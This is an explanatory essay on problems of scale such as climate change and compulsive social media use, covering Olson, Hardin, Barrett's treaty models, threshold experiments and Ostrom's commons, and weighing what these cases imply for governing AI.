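# Climate change, digital addiction and the control of powerful technology

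## What the comparison claims and the ideas it rests on

A problem of scale is a harm that arises when many actions, each tolerable alone, add up. Climate change is the usual example, and compulsive use of phones and social media is a more recent one. One driver's exhaust has practically no effect on the climate. Yet passenger vehicles together emitted about 20 percent of United States carbon dioxide, according to figures from the 2000s that Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) cite in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*. Similarly, a teenager who scrolls for one more hour loses a little sleep and gives her friends slightly more reason to be online too. When everyone in her school does the same, anyone who stays offline misses most of what their friends talk about.

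Writers on AI have recently drawn on both cases. A 2026 essay in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, calls AI "like climate change on steroids" because both carry some risk of catastrophe, even if small, both are global, and both could do irreversible damage. *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) argues that when social media was new, governments and users made the wrong choices about privacy, legal responsibility, taxes and which products to use, and that AI now presents much the same choices. All these writers worry about the loss of collective control, meaning the ability of the people affected to set and enforce limits on a technology through their institutions.

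Few people who draw the comparison spell out the reasoning. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. People make these harms themselves.
2. Nobody intends them.
3. Whoever acts gets the gain at once, while the cost falls on many people and comes late.
4. Advanced technology, AI above all, has the same form.
5. Therefore the record of climate change and social media tells us something about whether people can keep AI under control.

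It is hard to dispute that people cause both harms. The claim that nobody intends them is true of exhaust but only partly true of scrolling. Social media companies presumably didn't set out to deprive teenagers of sleep, but they do want them to spend the extra hour scrolling. According to Sanders and Schneier, Facebook was free when it opened to the public in 2006, and its only source of money was its users' attention and personal data. The split between private gain and shared harm is also clearer for driving, because a driver's exhaust goes into everybody's air, whereas a good part of the harm from scrolling falls on the teenager who does it.

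The comparison depends mostly on the claim that AI has the same form as climate change and digital addiction. Some AI dangers do have this form. A company that releases a risky model early collects the revenue, while other people bear most of any damage the model does. But the Resources essay lists powerful bioweapons among the plausible catastrophes, and these don't fit because somebody who releases a bioweapon intends the harm.

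The last step of the argument also needs support, because two problems can have the same form and end differently. Anyone who argues from the climate record to the future of AI has to show that the form of the problem produced that record, rather than factors specific to climate, such as lobbying by oil companies or the price of solar panels in 1995.

### The basic concepts

Five terms from economics and political science come up often in these debates. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the person whose choice caused it. For example, someone who plays loud music at two in the morning enjoys it but keeps the neighbours awake.

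A *public good*, as the economist Olson (1965) defined it in *The Logic of Collective Action*, is a good that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement even for a resident who refused to help pay for it. A stable climate is a public good for everybody, but some goods are public only for certain groups. In Olson's example, a parade is a public good for people who live in tall buildings above the route and a private one for people who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands.

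In a *collective action problem*, each actor gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. For example, each spectator at a football match can see better by standing up, but if everyone stands, nobody sees better than when they were all sitting, and they are all less comfortable.

*Free-riding* means benefiting from others' restraint without doing one's share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses air pollution as an example. If one person pollutes less, the difference is too small for anyone, including that person, to notice, so each person has a reason to leave the effort to others.

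*Lock-in* is a state in which past choices have made changing course very hard or impossible. A family that bought a house ten miles from the nearest bus stop will keep driving when petrol gets expensive. Sanders and Schneier see the same thing online, where people who have spent time building a following on a network find it hard to leave.

### Where the ideas come from

Olson argued that self-interested people who share an interest won't necessarily act on it, and that in large groups doing so is inconsistent with self-interest. Many economists and political scientists before him had assumed that people would act on a common interest much as one person acts on a personal interest.

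Olson's model was an industry of many small firms. They all want a high price for their product, but each also wants to sell more as long as the price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. So they all expand, the price drops, and (if demand doesn't grow much as the price falls) they end up with less profit than before. A firm that foresaw this and cut its own output would do even worse, because the price would fall anyway and it would have less to sell. Olson then pointed out that a lobby or a trade union has the same problem. A producer who gives time and money to a campaign for a tariff bears the whole expense of his contribution, but he gets the tariff whether or not he contributes.

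Olson considered two objections. The first is that a sensible member might stay loyal for fear that her leaving would lead others to leave. Olson answered that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so nobody changes plans because of it. The second is that feeling and ideology might lead people to contribute when self-interest doesn't. Olson tested this against the nation state, since patriotism is probably the strongest such motive that any organisation can draw on. He observed that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

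Olson's result holds even when everyone in the group agrees on the goal and how to reach it. For climate policy, this means that convincing every sceptic would not by itself cut emissions. Olson made exceptions for groups that can coerce their members or offer separate rewards only to those who contribute. He also made an exception for small groups, whose members may contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for them all.

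The famous illustration of this idea comes from the biologist Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which herdsmen share a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore adds animals, and together they ruin the pasture. Pollution follows the same logic, except that people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Each person's share of the damage is less than the cost of cleaning up his waste, so he pollutes. Because nobody can fence the air the way owners can fence a pasture, Hardin wanted laws and taxes, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

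Hardin's thesis is often quoted too broadly. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that an "unmanaged" commons ends in ruin, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that manage theirs. The 1968 essay also linked shared pastures to dangerous technology from its first paragraph. It opened with the nuclear arms race and the judgment of two experts that each side was gaining military power and losing security, a dilemma with "no technical solution".

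Hardin's herdsmen could in principle meet and vote. Levin and colleagues asked what happens when the problem is global and the clock is running. They named climate change a "super wicked" problem, building on an older term, "wicked", for policy problems with no clear end point and little chance to learn by trial and error. A super wicked problem has four features:

- Time is running out. Americans who lost the fight for universal health care in 1993 could regroup and try again under President Obama. Campaigners on climate may get no second attempt, since the atmosphere responds to emissions whatever a legislature does.
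- The people who want to end the problem also cause it. Every climate campaigner has a carbon footprint.
- The central authority that the problem calls for is weak or doesn't exist.
- Partly for these reasons, policy discounts the future irrationally. Levin and colleagues compare this to a smoker who knows the risks and lights up anyway.

The proposed remedy also draws on the example of the smoker, who can pay someone on Monday to hide the cigarettes she will crave on Thursday. On this view, governments should use lock-in for good ends by looking for policies that start small, become hard to reverse and then spread.

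Compulsive scrolling fits this list badly because national legislatures have authority over the companies that operate in their countries, and nobody has named a date after which it will be too late to act. AI fits better. The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and also that slowing the technology down, if it were possible, "would likely be a good thing". Anthropic closely resembles the campaigner with the carbon footprint, except that its share of the problem is not small.

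The comparison often rests on a broader idea, that humanity's power grows faster than its wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan made this claim in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), and the philosopher Toby Ord took it up in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to human survival. The biologist E. O. Wilson had his own version, which Kyler (2026) quotes in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*: "We have Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology."

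"Wisdom" can mean several things here. If it means what individuals know and how well they judge, then Olson's argument implies that more of it would not help much, because people who understand a problem perfectly still free-ride. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues similarly that people already know they should stop burning fossil fuels, and that the obstacles are social, economic and political. The claim is more plausible if wisdom includes institutions. It then comes close to an observation that the same paper credits to Thorstein Veblen, who wrote more than a century ago that technology evolves faster than institutions.

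### Three uses of the analogy

*AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, defines an analogy as a comparison between non-identical things with a "predictive or explanatory effect". Its examples show that analogies can also affect what people want done. Someone who compares AI with climate change or social media may therefore be trying to explain, predict or persuade. Each of these uses needs different evidence, and a writer can easily shift from one to another.

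The first claim is an explanation, that AI companies race for the same kind of reason that drivers drive. Testing it requires evidence about incentives: who gains from each step, who is harmed and when, and whether an actor who held back alone would lose by it. The Resources essay makes such a claim when it argues that, without federal rules, no AI company has an incentive to slow down. A company that slowed down alone and lost nothing would be evidence against this claim. The number of companies might also count against it. Olson said that his reasoning about large groups does not fully apply to small ones, and the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at the limit of current capability, seem much closer to a small group than the world's drivers do.

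Using climate to predict what will happen with AI takes a stronger comparison. Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate*, a 2026 newsletter essay, predicts that the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI and the intergovernmental dialogue that followed it will achieve almost nothing. It argues that the world has already tried scientific reports and speeches on climate. The UN's climate panel first reported in 1990, and by the essay's count emissions have since risen by more than half.

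That is a forecast from one case. To support it, someone would have to collect past problems with the same structure, chosen without regard to how they ended, and count the outcomes. At least one ended well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that successfully addressed the depletion of the ozone layer. Even the climate outlook has improved. The journalist Chico Harlan, in an article that *Asharq Al-Awsat* carried in Arabic, notes that earlier projections allowed for 4°C of warming, while current policies and trends point to 2.6°C, which is still well above what governments have called tolerable.

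*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) checks a different comparison more systematically. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Some of these works acknowledge a basic weakness of the method, which is that nobody can see what would have happened if history had gone differently. Hatz's more useful finding is that much of what the analogy offers doesn't depend on close similarity. A past case can supply concepts, show which approaches failed, or make an ambitious proposal seem possible. Close similarity becomes essential when someone wants to apply a policy from one field directly in another. By that standard, the climate comparison could be useful even if its forecasts are poor.

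In the press, the comparison is used most often to persuade. Krugman (2026), in the subtitle of *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity*, calls AI and climate "the same story of mass destruction". Experiments can test whether such a line works on audiences. The Institute for Law & AI describes a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law-and-order responses, while people who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public-health measures. Most "virus" readers still favored law and order, but by a smaller majority than the "beast" readers.

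None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. We also need to check what a persuasive comparison leads people to believe, and this one can lead them to think that the two dangers are equally well understood. Harlan carefully distinguishes them in his article, which appeared in English as The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). He writes that the science linking fossil fuels to warming is settled and the remedies exist, whereas the catastrophes that people fear from AI remain mostly speculation. Ord tells him that AI is the greater threat to humanity's survival. Harlan also quotes Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, who objects that climate change is already killing people while AI takes up everyone's attention.

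The comparison can also calm people. A *New York Times* essay that Antena 3 summarised in *Gândirea apocaliptică* (Romanian for "apocalyptic thinking") treats alarm about climate, smartphones and AI as examples of the same habit of taking a rising trend and calling it humanity's possible fate. The essay does say that some of these alarms will prove better founded than others.

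## How individually sensible choices add up to shared harm

Olson's argument about large groups was informal. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) proved a version of it for countries that negotiate treaties. His model requires only arithmetic, and one numerical example shows most of its implications.

### Twenty countries and one atmosphere

Suppose the world consists of twenty identical countries, each of which can cut its pollution by one unit. Making the cut costs a country 3.5. Clean air spreads, so each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it.

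A government that cuts emissions pays 3.5 and gets back 1, which leaves it 2.5 worse off than if it had not cut. This holds whether the other nineteen countries all cut or all do nothing, because a country benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own. So no country cuts, and each gets 0. If all twenty had cut, each would have received 20 for its 3.5, a net gain of 16.5. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, a collective action problem in which each party does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do.

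A cut is worth 20 to the world, almost six times its cost, but the government that pays for it receives only a twentieth of the benefit. Every government understands this, but, as in Olson's argument, understanding it doesn't change the outcome.

Firms in this position could sign a contract and have a court enforce it, but countries mostly can't. Barrett pointed out in a paper for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, that an injured country may go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept the punishment if it loses. A treaty therefore has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each party prefers to keep even though no authority can force it to.

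### Why the treaty stops at four members

In Barrett's model, countries first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. Barrett also optimistically assumes that members always keep their promises.

Countries outside the treaty never cut emissions, for the reason just given. Members cut only if there are enough of them to make it worthwhile. If three members cut, each gains 3 and loses 3.5, so a three-member treaty produces no cuts. With four members, each has a net gain of 0.5 from cutting (4 − 3.5), so they go ahead.

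| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (nobody cuts) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16.5 | – | 19 |

If one country leaves a treaty with ten members, the other nine keep cutting emissions because they still gain by it. The country that left now gets 9 without cutting, instead of the 6.5 it got as a member. Other members have the same reason to leave, until only four are left. If one of those four leaves, the remaining three stop cutting and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5, so all four stay. No outsider wants to join them either, since its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5. Barrett's general rule is that the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 3.5 here.

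This treaty is only slightly better than nothing. The world gains 66 out of a possible 330, with each of the four members gaining 0.5 and each of the sixteen outsiders gaining 4. The members do the work but gain an eighth as much as the outsiders, so every country would like four others to be the members. Barrett notes that if countries chose in turn, the early ones would all stay out and the last few would have to join.

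The number four assumes that each country cuts either one unit or nothing. In the version that Barrett described for the FAO, ten countries choose how much to cut, and each further unit costs more than the one before. Members cut more when a country joins and less when one leaves. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* (2016), which borrows the theory to study infectious disease, calls this a carrot-and-stick mechanism and notes that members also hurt themselves when they punish a departure. The mechanism can hold three countries together, but not four. Without a treaty, each country gets 3,800. In a treaty of three, each member gets 4,600, the same as it would get by leaving. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The treaty of three raises world benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

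With other cost and benefit curves, the stable treaty can have any number of members, from none to all, but Barrett found that large treaties were stable only where cooperation had little to add. In the twenty-country example, if the cost of a cut rises to 18.5, nineteen countries join, but full cooperation is then worth only 30 to the whole world, and the treaty delivers 28.5 of it. If the cost falls to 1.5, full cooperation is worth 370, but only two countries join and the treaty delivers 37. When cuts are cheap, even a small group of members will keep cutting after one leaves, so a country can leave and still benefit from the others' cuts. Barrett had reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion from two earlier models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994).

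Real countries differ enormously in size, which helps a little. A VoxEU column, *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, argues from a related model that climate talks would do better if they included only the twenty or so largest emitters. According to the column, emissions would still fall even if those talks split into two or three rival treaties.

### Why meeting again does not solve it

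One objection is that countries deal with each other for decades, so a country that cheats this year can suffer for it next year. Game theorists have shown that any number of players can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoners' dilemma if they are patient enough. All twenty countries could vow to cut emissions for as long as everyone else does, and to stop forever if anyone cheats. If they were patient enough and believed each other's vows, none would cheat.

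Barrett considers a milder punishment than eternal revenge, in which a country that cheats and then offers to make amends must cut emissions alone for one round while the others rest. Each of the other nineteen gets 1 in that round, but would get 16.5 if they forgave the cheat at once and all went back to cutting. Their diplomats, meeting together, can see this, so they forgive. The threat of punishment therefore doesn't deter a country that expects to be forgiven.

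With four countries, each of the three punishers gets 1 by punishing and only 0.5 by forgiving, so punishing is the better choice. With five countries, forgiving brings 1.5, so the threat of punishment fails. The limit is therefore again four, but for a different reason.

The argument depends on what Barrett calls collective rationality, the assumption that governments will always renegotiate when every one of them gains by it. One objection is that real governments hold grudges and care about their reputation in other negotiations, where being known for carrying out threats may make it easier to get their way later. Barrett's model leaves this out. But these motives would have to sustain a strange threat, since nineteen countries would be damaging their own climate to punish the twentieth.

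### What a penalty has to do

A country that stays outside a working treaty saves 3.5 and loses 1, so it gains 2.5 by staying out. Members can remove that advantage by imposing a penalty of more than 2.5 on outsiders. If nineteen countries cut and the last one stays out, it gets 19 minus the penalty, compared with 16.5 if it joins. A penalty of 2 would be too small, because the last country would still get 17 by staying out. The same threshold applies to every earlier recruit, so once four countries have a treaty running, a penalty above 2.5 will make each of the other sixteen prefer to join.

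2.5 is small compared with the 16.5 that every country stands to gain from full cooperation. The difficulty is finding a penalty that the members will really impose. They could threaten to stop cutting, but each of them would lose 15.5 over one holdout. The problem remains even if imposing the penalty would leave each member only 0.2 worse off. The members would accept that loss to bring the holdout in, since its cut is worth 1 to each of them. But if the holdout has already ignored the threat, each member is 0.2 better off if they don't carry it out.

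A penalty is therefore credible only if imposing it leaves the members at least as well off as not imposing it. Trade restrictions sometimes meet this condition. If polluting factories move to a country outside the treaty, the members lose both the factories and the cleaner air they paid for, and blocking that country's goods protects both. Barrett credits the threat of such restrictions with deterring free-riders in the Montreal Protocol. The threat is weaker when restrictions mainly raise prices for the members' own shoppers.

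Trade restrictions are also useful because they hurt excluded countries more as membership grows. Suppose each member that imposes them adds 0.25 to the penalty. Four members can impose a penalty of only 1, so the treaty stays at four. With more than ten members, the penalty exceeds 2.5 and everyone else joins. Such a treaty should therefore take effect only once, for example, twelve countries have ratified it, rather than starting with whoever is willing.

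A clause requiring all twenty countries to join would work only if they believed it would be enforced. Each would then join, because staying out would sink the treaty and leave everyone with 0. But if nineteen had signed and the last refused, the nineteen could each get 15.5 by going ahead without it, so they would amend the clause.

Much of the legal debate about treaties concerns whether members comply. The legal scholars Chayes and Chayes argued that countries generally keep the agreements they sign, for reasons that have little to do with sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that countries comply because they sign agreements that ask for little. Barrett thinks both may be right but that both underrate the problem of getting countries to join. In his model, sixteen countries stay out even though every member complies perfectly. International law obliges countries to keep the treaties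 they have joined without obliging them to join any. Barrett also shows that a penalty strong enough to stop countries leaving will stop them cheating too, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave as though it had left.

Rewards are an alternative. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* (2021) proposes that members pay into a common fund at the start and get money back according to how much they cut emissions. A member that stops cutting loses refunds, so other countries don't have to start a trade war to penalize it. The scheme still needs countries willing to put in the money. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* (2019) reports a model in which the best policy is to reward cooperators while they are few, then switch to punishing defectors once defectors are few. The paper acknowledges that the punishment stage is hard to carry out in climate agreements.

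### Problems with other payoffs

Everything so far follows from each country being 2.5 worse off if it makes a cut, whatever the others do. Many shared problems don't have this feature, and small changes to the twenty-country example can turn the prisoners' dilemma into an easier problem.

Suppose clean technology gets cheaper as more countries buy it, so that cutting emissions costs a country only 0.5 once ten others are cutting. A country then gains 0.5 by cutting if at least ten others do, but still loses 2.5 if fewer do. The two stable outcomes are that every country cuts or that none does. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, because each player will cooperate if assured that enough others will. *Earth stewardship* (2022), a review of ways to bring about environmental change, describes a similar shift, in which each nation prefers to do its part if most others have committed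 to do theirs.

In an assurance game, a temporary incentive can secure cooperation without a permanent penalty. If someone paid the first ten countries slightly more than 2.5 each to join, the eleventh would join because it was profitable. The first ten would then have no reason to quit, so the payments could soon stop. Teenagers' phone use probably has some of this structure. A girl who would gladly leave an app if her friends did too needs them to leave at the same time, and a fine is unnecessary.

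Thresholds can have the same effect. Suppose cutting again costs each country 3.5, and a catastrophe will cost every country 30 unless all twenty cut. If nineteen are cutting, the last country will cut too, because it can pay 3.5 to avoid losing 30. Fear of the catastrophe replaces the penalty, so no country has to impose one on another. But it is also stable for nobody to cut, because a country that cuts alone can't prevent the catastrophe.

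This works only if countries know where the threshold is. Suppose the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be any number from one to twenty. Each cut then lowers the risk of catastrophe by a twentieth, which is worth 1.5 to the country that makes it. Adding the usual benefit of 1 gives 2.5, still less than the cost of 3.5. So nobody cuts, although each cut is worth 50 to the world. The catastrophe is as bad as before, but the prisoners' dilemma has returned. If scientists could establish that the number lay between sixteen and twenty, each cut in that range would be worth 7 to the country that makes it, and full cooperation would be stable again.

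### Total effort, weakest link and single best effort

Barrett later sorted global public goods by how individual contributions combine. The classification in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) includes three types that matter here.

A *total effort* good depends on the sum of what everyone does. The original twenty-country model is an example, and so is the climate, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Free-riding is worst for this type of good, and the remedies are penalties, payments or cheaper technology. Protecting the ozone layer also depended on total effort, but Barrett (1998) argued that the benefits were so large relative to the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the harmful chemicals even if no other country did. The same happens in the twenty-country model when the cost of a cut falls below 1. The remaining tasks were to bring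 in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to them.

A *weakest link* good depends on whoever does least. Eradicating smallpox was like this, because as long as the virus circulated in one country, every other country had to keep vaccinating. In the model, suppose each country gets 20 if all of them cut and nothing if even one does not. Any country that expects the others to cut will then cut too, so there is no temptation to free-ride. The likely holdout is a country that can't afford the 3.5, and the other nineteen can cover its bill for less than 0.2 each. The sensible remedy is to send that country money and doctors, not to threaten it with sanctions.

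A *single best effort* good depends on whoever does the most. If an asteroid were approaching, one successful mission to deflect it would save everyone. Suppose that one country can secure a benefit of 20 for every country by paying 3.5. It will do so for its own sake if nobody else will. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". But if several countries could pay, each may wait for another to do it. Another problem is that a country able to cool the planet by itself, by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, might do so whether or not its neighbours agreed. Because the incentive to act is already strong enough in such a case, the world needs rules about who may act.

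AI safety has features of more than one type of public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues first treat it as a total-effort good. Each company pays for its own safety measures but can't capture all the benefits, so companies together spend too little. They also suggest that great powers may act as a privileged group and set safety standards for their own reasons, to everyone's benefit. This seems most plausible for research, since a method that makes AI systems more reliable can help every developer once somebody publishes it. But Blomquist and colleagues argue that some safety work also makes systems more capable, and governments may not want to share that work.

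If one badly controlled system could do worldwide damage, then safety is also a weakest-link good, and the most careful company can't make up for the least careful one. The first reading implies that a government should pay for research and publish it, while the second implies that it has to reach every developer capable of building such a system, including the least willing. The smallpox remedy applies only partly, because a careless developer may be short of time rather than money, especially in a race where each developer expects to gain by being first.

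### Groups that had to reach a target

The theory predicts when people will cooperate, and researchers have tested its predictions on volunteers playing games for cash. Most of these experiments derive from one in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008).

In one experiment, students in groups of six each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it held less, the students risked losing everything they had left. The probability of loss was 90 per cent in some groups, 50 per cent in others and 10 per cent in the rest, and the students knew it in advance.

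If every student paid €2 in each round, the group would reach the target and each student would be sure to keep €20. If nobody paid, each student would keep an average of €4 at 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. So paying was clearly right at 90 per cent risk, made no difference on average at 50 per cent and was a mistake at 10 per cent. Five of ten groups reached the target at 90 per cent, one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

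The students who faced a 10 per cent risk were right not to pay, so not all of these failures show that groups can't cooperate, as people sometimes claim. The result at 90 per cent is the troubling one. Half of those groups narrowly missed a target that was plainly worth reaching, so their members had paid most of the cost and then usually lost the rest of their money as well.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups of players nearly always avoided crossing a damaging threshold when they knew where it was, even if they didn't know how much damage crossing it would do. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

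In a 2014 follow-up, the same two economists varied how unsure players were about the number of chips the group had to buy. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each of ten players received €11 to spend and another €20 to protect. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1.00, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. In one treatment the required number was exactly 150. In the others it was drawn at random from a range around 150, which was wider in some treatments than in others.

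If the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, buying one additional expensive chip cut the risk of disaster by about one percentage point. That reduction was worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also received the 5 cents paid for every chip, so a chip that cost €1 returned about 20 cents. With a narrower range, each chip would reduce the risk by more.

| Possible thresholds | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
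|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | about €15 for the chip that completes the target | 80% |
| 145–155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

The drop to zero comes where a chip is worth less to its buyer than its price. At the widest range, a chip was worth €2 to the ten players together but only 20 cents to the one who paid for it, which is the same dilemma the twenty countries face. The percentages are rough because each treatment had only ten groups, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

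This matters for climate policy because nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are. Hurlstone and colleagues note that one well-known estimate puts the limit for preserving the great ice sheets somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The 2°C target is a line governments agreed on, and a country can doubt that anything dramatic happens just beyond it.

### Whether better information helps

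If uncertainty about the threshold destroys cooperation, scientists might restore cooperation by detecting warning signs as the threshold approaches. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people in groups of six. The game was much like the one Milinski and colleagues used, but played in dollars, and a group that failed to reach the threshold was certain to lose 90 per cent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In round six, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed to either $84–$156 or $108–$132.

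The wider signal didn't restore cooperation. The narrower one increased contributions and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A group that had held back for the first five rounds had little time to catch up. The incentive to contribute also remained weak. Even after the narrow signal, a player with $20 left who contributed one more dollar reduced their expected loss by only about 75 cents.

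Hurlstone and colleagues also report that in earlier threshold games, when the threshold was certain, players proposed a target for the group, pledged their share and then paid it. When it was uncertain, they pledged less than their proposals required and paid less than they pledged. Groups with an uncertain threshold still contributed more than groups with no threshold, so warning people about a threshold may do some good even if nobody knows where it is.

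Somebody usually has to pay for information. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which players can pay to learn the threshold before they decide whether to contribute. A player gains by contributing only if her chance of being decisive exceeds the cost of contributing, as a share of her endowment, divided by the risk of loss. If contributing takes a tenth of her money and failure brings a 90 per cent risk of losing everything, she needs more than an 11 per cent chance that her contribution will decide whether the group reaches the threshold.

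Information is never worth more to a player than the cost of contributing. If she would have contributed anyway, the most it can do is save her a wasted contribution. Fernández Domingos and colleagues show that the same limit applies to a player who would otherwise have kept her money. In their simulations, cheap information made groups more successful and expensive information made them less successful.

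When buyers shared what they learned, groups began to cooperate at lower levels of risk. Knowledge of the threshold became a public good, so other players could free-ride on it, but above a certain level of risk the buyers still did better than those who waited for someone else to buy. Fernández Domingos and colleagues then let information spread through a network. Honest errors in passing it on did little harm, but deliberate falsehoods did a lot, especially when they started from the best-connected players. Players who paid to see the truth for themselves kept the damage local. The players were simulated and copied whatever strategy had been earning more, so these results are predictions that researchers could test on people.

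Communication also helps, at least among people. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues summarise, a computer made three players in each group of six contribute the maximum for three rounds and the other three contribute nothing. Once players could choose for themselves, those who had contributed nothing, and so were richer, went on giving much less. When players could announce pledges, the rich offered to make up for their late start, the poor believed them, and far more groups reached the target. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups. It worked by keeping cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind, and had no effect on determined free-riders.

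### Voting for people who are not there yet

In all these games, the people who make the sacrifice also benefit from it. With climate change, the people who benefit live decades later. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) designed a game around this gap in *Cooperating with the Future*. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five players, but the first group earns nothing for its restraint. If they take more, the next group gets nothing.

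When each player decided alone, groups almost always destroyed the pool within a few generations. Most players were willing to hold back, but a minority took so much that this restraint made no difference. When Hauser and colleagues had the players vote on how much each of them should take, and gave everyone the median of the votes, groups consistently preserved the pool. Voting restrained the greedy minority and reassured those who were willing to hold back as long as others did. It failed when some players could ignore the result.

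The median country in the twenty-country world would also vote for everyone to cut emissions, but no institution exists whose votes bind the countries that are outvoted.

### What student games can show about states

Unlike a student playing with €40, a finance minister spends other people's money, answers to voters and lobbies, and will probably have left office by the time the damage comes. Most of these games also divide the burden equally and state the rules clearly, whereas in real negotiations both are in dispute. So we can't use the games' percentages, such as the 80 per cent of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups that avoided a known threshold, to estimate the odds that 190 governments would do the same.

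Games are good at showing what happens when one feature changes and everything else stays the same. The threshold experiments are convincing because cooperation collapsed where the theory predicted it would, and the theory explained why. States that face the same incentives have no obvious reason to do better, unless they can change those incentives with penalties, payments or binding promises.

Some researchers have tried to make laboratory experiments more like real politics. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided eighteen players into six "countries" of three and had them play three games of ten rounds each. In the version he and his co-authors published the next year, the countries elected representatives and tended to choose selfish ones. These representatives contributed less, and the fairer players made up most of the shortfall to avoid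 disaster. The groups often reached the target this way, but the burden was shared very unevenly.

The opposite error is to assume that a result from one kind of group will hold for every other kind. Barrett warns against extrapolating from one setting to another, and his example is the research usually cited against Hardin, Olson and Barrett himself.

### Communities that govern their commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom collected cases of people managing a shared pasture, fishery or irrigation system themselves, some for centuries. The Swiss village of Törbel had a rule, written down in 1517, that nobody could send more cows to the common alp than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check because everyone could see how much hay a neighbour had.

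In the Turkish fishing port of Alanya, too many boats had been competing for the best spots. During the 1970s, the local fishers listed the fishing sites, spacing them so that nets at one wouldn't block the fish at the next. Every September they drew lots for starting places, and each day every boat moved to the next site, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Anyone who went to the wrong site would meet the fisher assigned to it that day, so enforcing the rules took almost no effort.

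Ostrom also studied commons that had failed. Comparing them with the successes, she drew up eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to what they get.
- Most of those who live under the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors watch both the resource and its users, and answer to the users.
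- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- There is a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- Higher authorities accept the users' right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones, nested inside each other.

Ostrom offered these as regularities in her cases and was cautious about calling them causes. Experiments can test some of them. *Learning from regulatory failure* (2024) reports on groups that shared a resource and could talk about how to run it. Of these groups, 96 per cent agreed on a plan to conserve the resource, but only about a third set up any way of enforcing it. Those that did earned more, with a median of about 398 tokens compared with 358. Groups that coordinated their penalties did best in the final round of talks and needed fewer penalties over time. More than half of all the groups discussed penalties and decided against them, which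 suggests that people underrate enforcement when making friendly plans.

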